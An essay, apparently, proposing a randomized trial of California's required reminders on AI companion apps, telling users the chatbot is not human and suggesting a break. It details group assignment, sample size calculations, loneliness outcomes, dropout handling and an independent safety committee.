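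If a safeguard seems likely to help but the company can't introduce it everywhere at once, the company can choose at random who gets it first. Everyone eventually gets the safeguard, and the people still waiting form a control group for a few months. This method is better for measuring quick effects than slow ones, because the comparison ends when everyone has the safeguard.

### A trial of reminders on a companion app

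The two messages in California's reminder are good candidates for a trial because they are easy to deliver, already required by law, and could have opposite effects. A suggestion to take a break might lead someone to go to bed or see a friend, while a notice that the chatbot isn't human might only make them sad.

The participants would be adults who have at least two sessions of 30 minutes or more on a companion app in a typical week. They would live in places where the law doesn't already require such reminders for adults, which excludes New York. The trial would exclude anyone with recent suicidal thoughts and give them help. At least a third of participants would score high on loneliness, since lonely people are the ones Laestadius and Campos-Castillo worry about.

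The app would randomly assign each person to one of four groups for six months. After 30 minutes of continuous use, they would see

- nothing,
- a notice that the chatbot is not human,
- a suggestion to take a break, or
- both messages.

Every group would keep the app's crisis referrals and other protections. The first group would see no message, not even a neutral one, because legislators need to know what happens with and without a reminder. Half the participants would see the notice and half would not, and the same would be true of the break suggestion, so everyone's results would help measure the effect of each.

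The main outcome would be loneliness at six months. To detect a difference of 0.1, the researchers would need about 1,570 people in each half at the end. If 30 percent drop out, enrolling 4,500 would leave 3,150, which is enough. Testing two messages requires a stricter significance threshold of 2.5 percent for each, which raises the requirement to about 1,900 per half. Adjusting for starting loneliness lowers it again. If loneliness at the start and loneliness at the end have a correlation of 0.6, the requirement is multiplied by 1 − 0.6² = 0.64, giving about 1,220 per half. The trial would be too small to show precisely whether the two messages work differently in combination.

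| When | What the researchers would record |
|---|---|
| Before the trial | Loneliness, depression, anxiety, dependence on the chatbot, contact with friends and family |
| Throughout | Time on the app, and whether people leave within five minutes of a message |
| After one, three and six months | The same questionnaires, dinners eaten alone, and use of other chatbots |
| One month after the messages stop | The same questionnaires again, to see what persists |

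People who delete the app would stay in the trial, because leaving may be the best or the worst effect of a reminder. The researchers would pay participants for completed surveys whether or not they still used the app, and would count everyone's results in the group the app had assigned them to. The surveys must also ask about other chatbots, because a reminder that cuts use by 20 minutes a day achieves little if people spend those minutes on a competitor's app.

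Participants would agree in advance to see on-screen messages during long sessions, without learning which messages the researchers were comparing. This reduces the effect of participants' expectations on the results, though anyone who sees a break prompt can guess its purpose. Sharing transcripts would be a separate choice, so people who want private conversations could still take part.

An independent committee, including a psychiatrist and someone who uses companion apps, would review the results after one and three months. It would withdraw a message if people who saw it were clearly more likely to become depressed or anxious than people who didn't. If 7 percent get worse anyway, as in the advice trial, the full sample would be large enough to detect a rise to about 10 percent. A clinician would contact any participant whose survey answers suggested immediate danger.

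The researchers would publish the plan before the trial starts, including how they would interpret each result. If a message made no difference on average, the 95 percent interval would extend about 0.06 standard deviations either way, which would rule out all but a very small average effect. If the notice made the loneliest participants worse off, that would be a reason to drop it for them, even if others benefited. With about 1,050 of the loneliest participants remaining at the end, the trial could detect an effect of about 0.14 standard deviations in that group.

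The researchers could also use the six-month results to test proxies. In half the participants, they could learn how well the first month's measures predict loneliness at six months. They could then check whether those measures correctly predict each message's effect on six-month loneliness in the other half. If they do, later trials of similar messages could finish in a month.

California's law is meant for minors, and results from adults may not apply to them. A later trial could enroll teenagers who agree to take part and whose parents consent. It couldn't remove the reminder required every three hours, but the law sets only a minimum, so researchers could keep that reminder for everyone and randomly assign some teenagers to get an earlier one as well. They could show it after 30 minutes, because far more teenagers would see a reminder then than at three hours.
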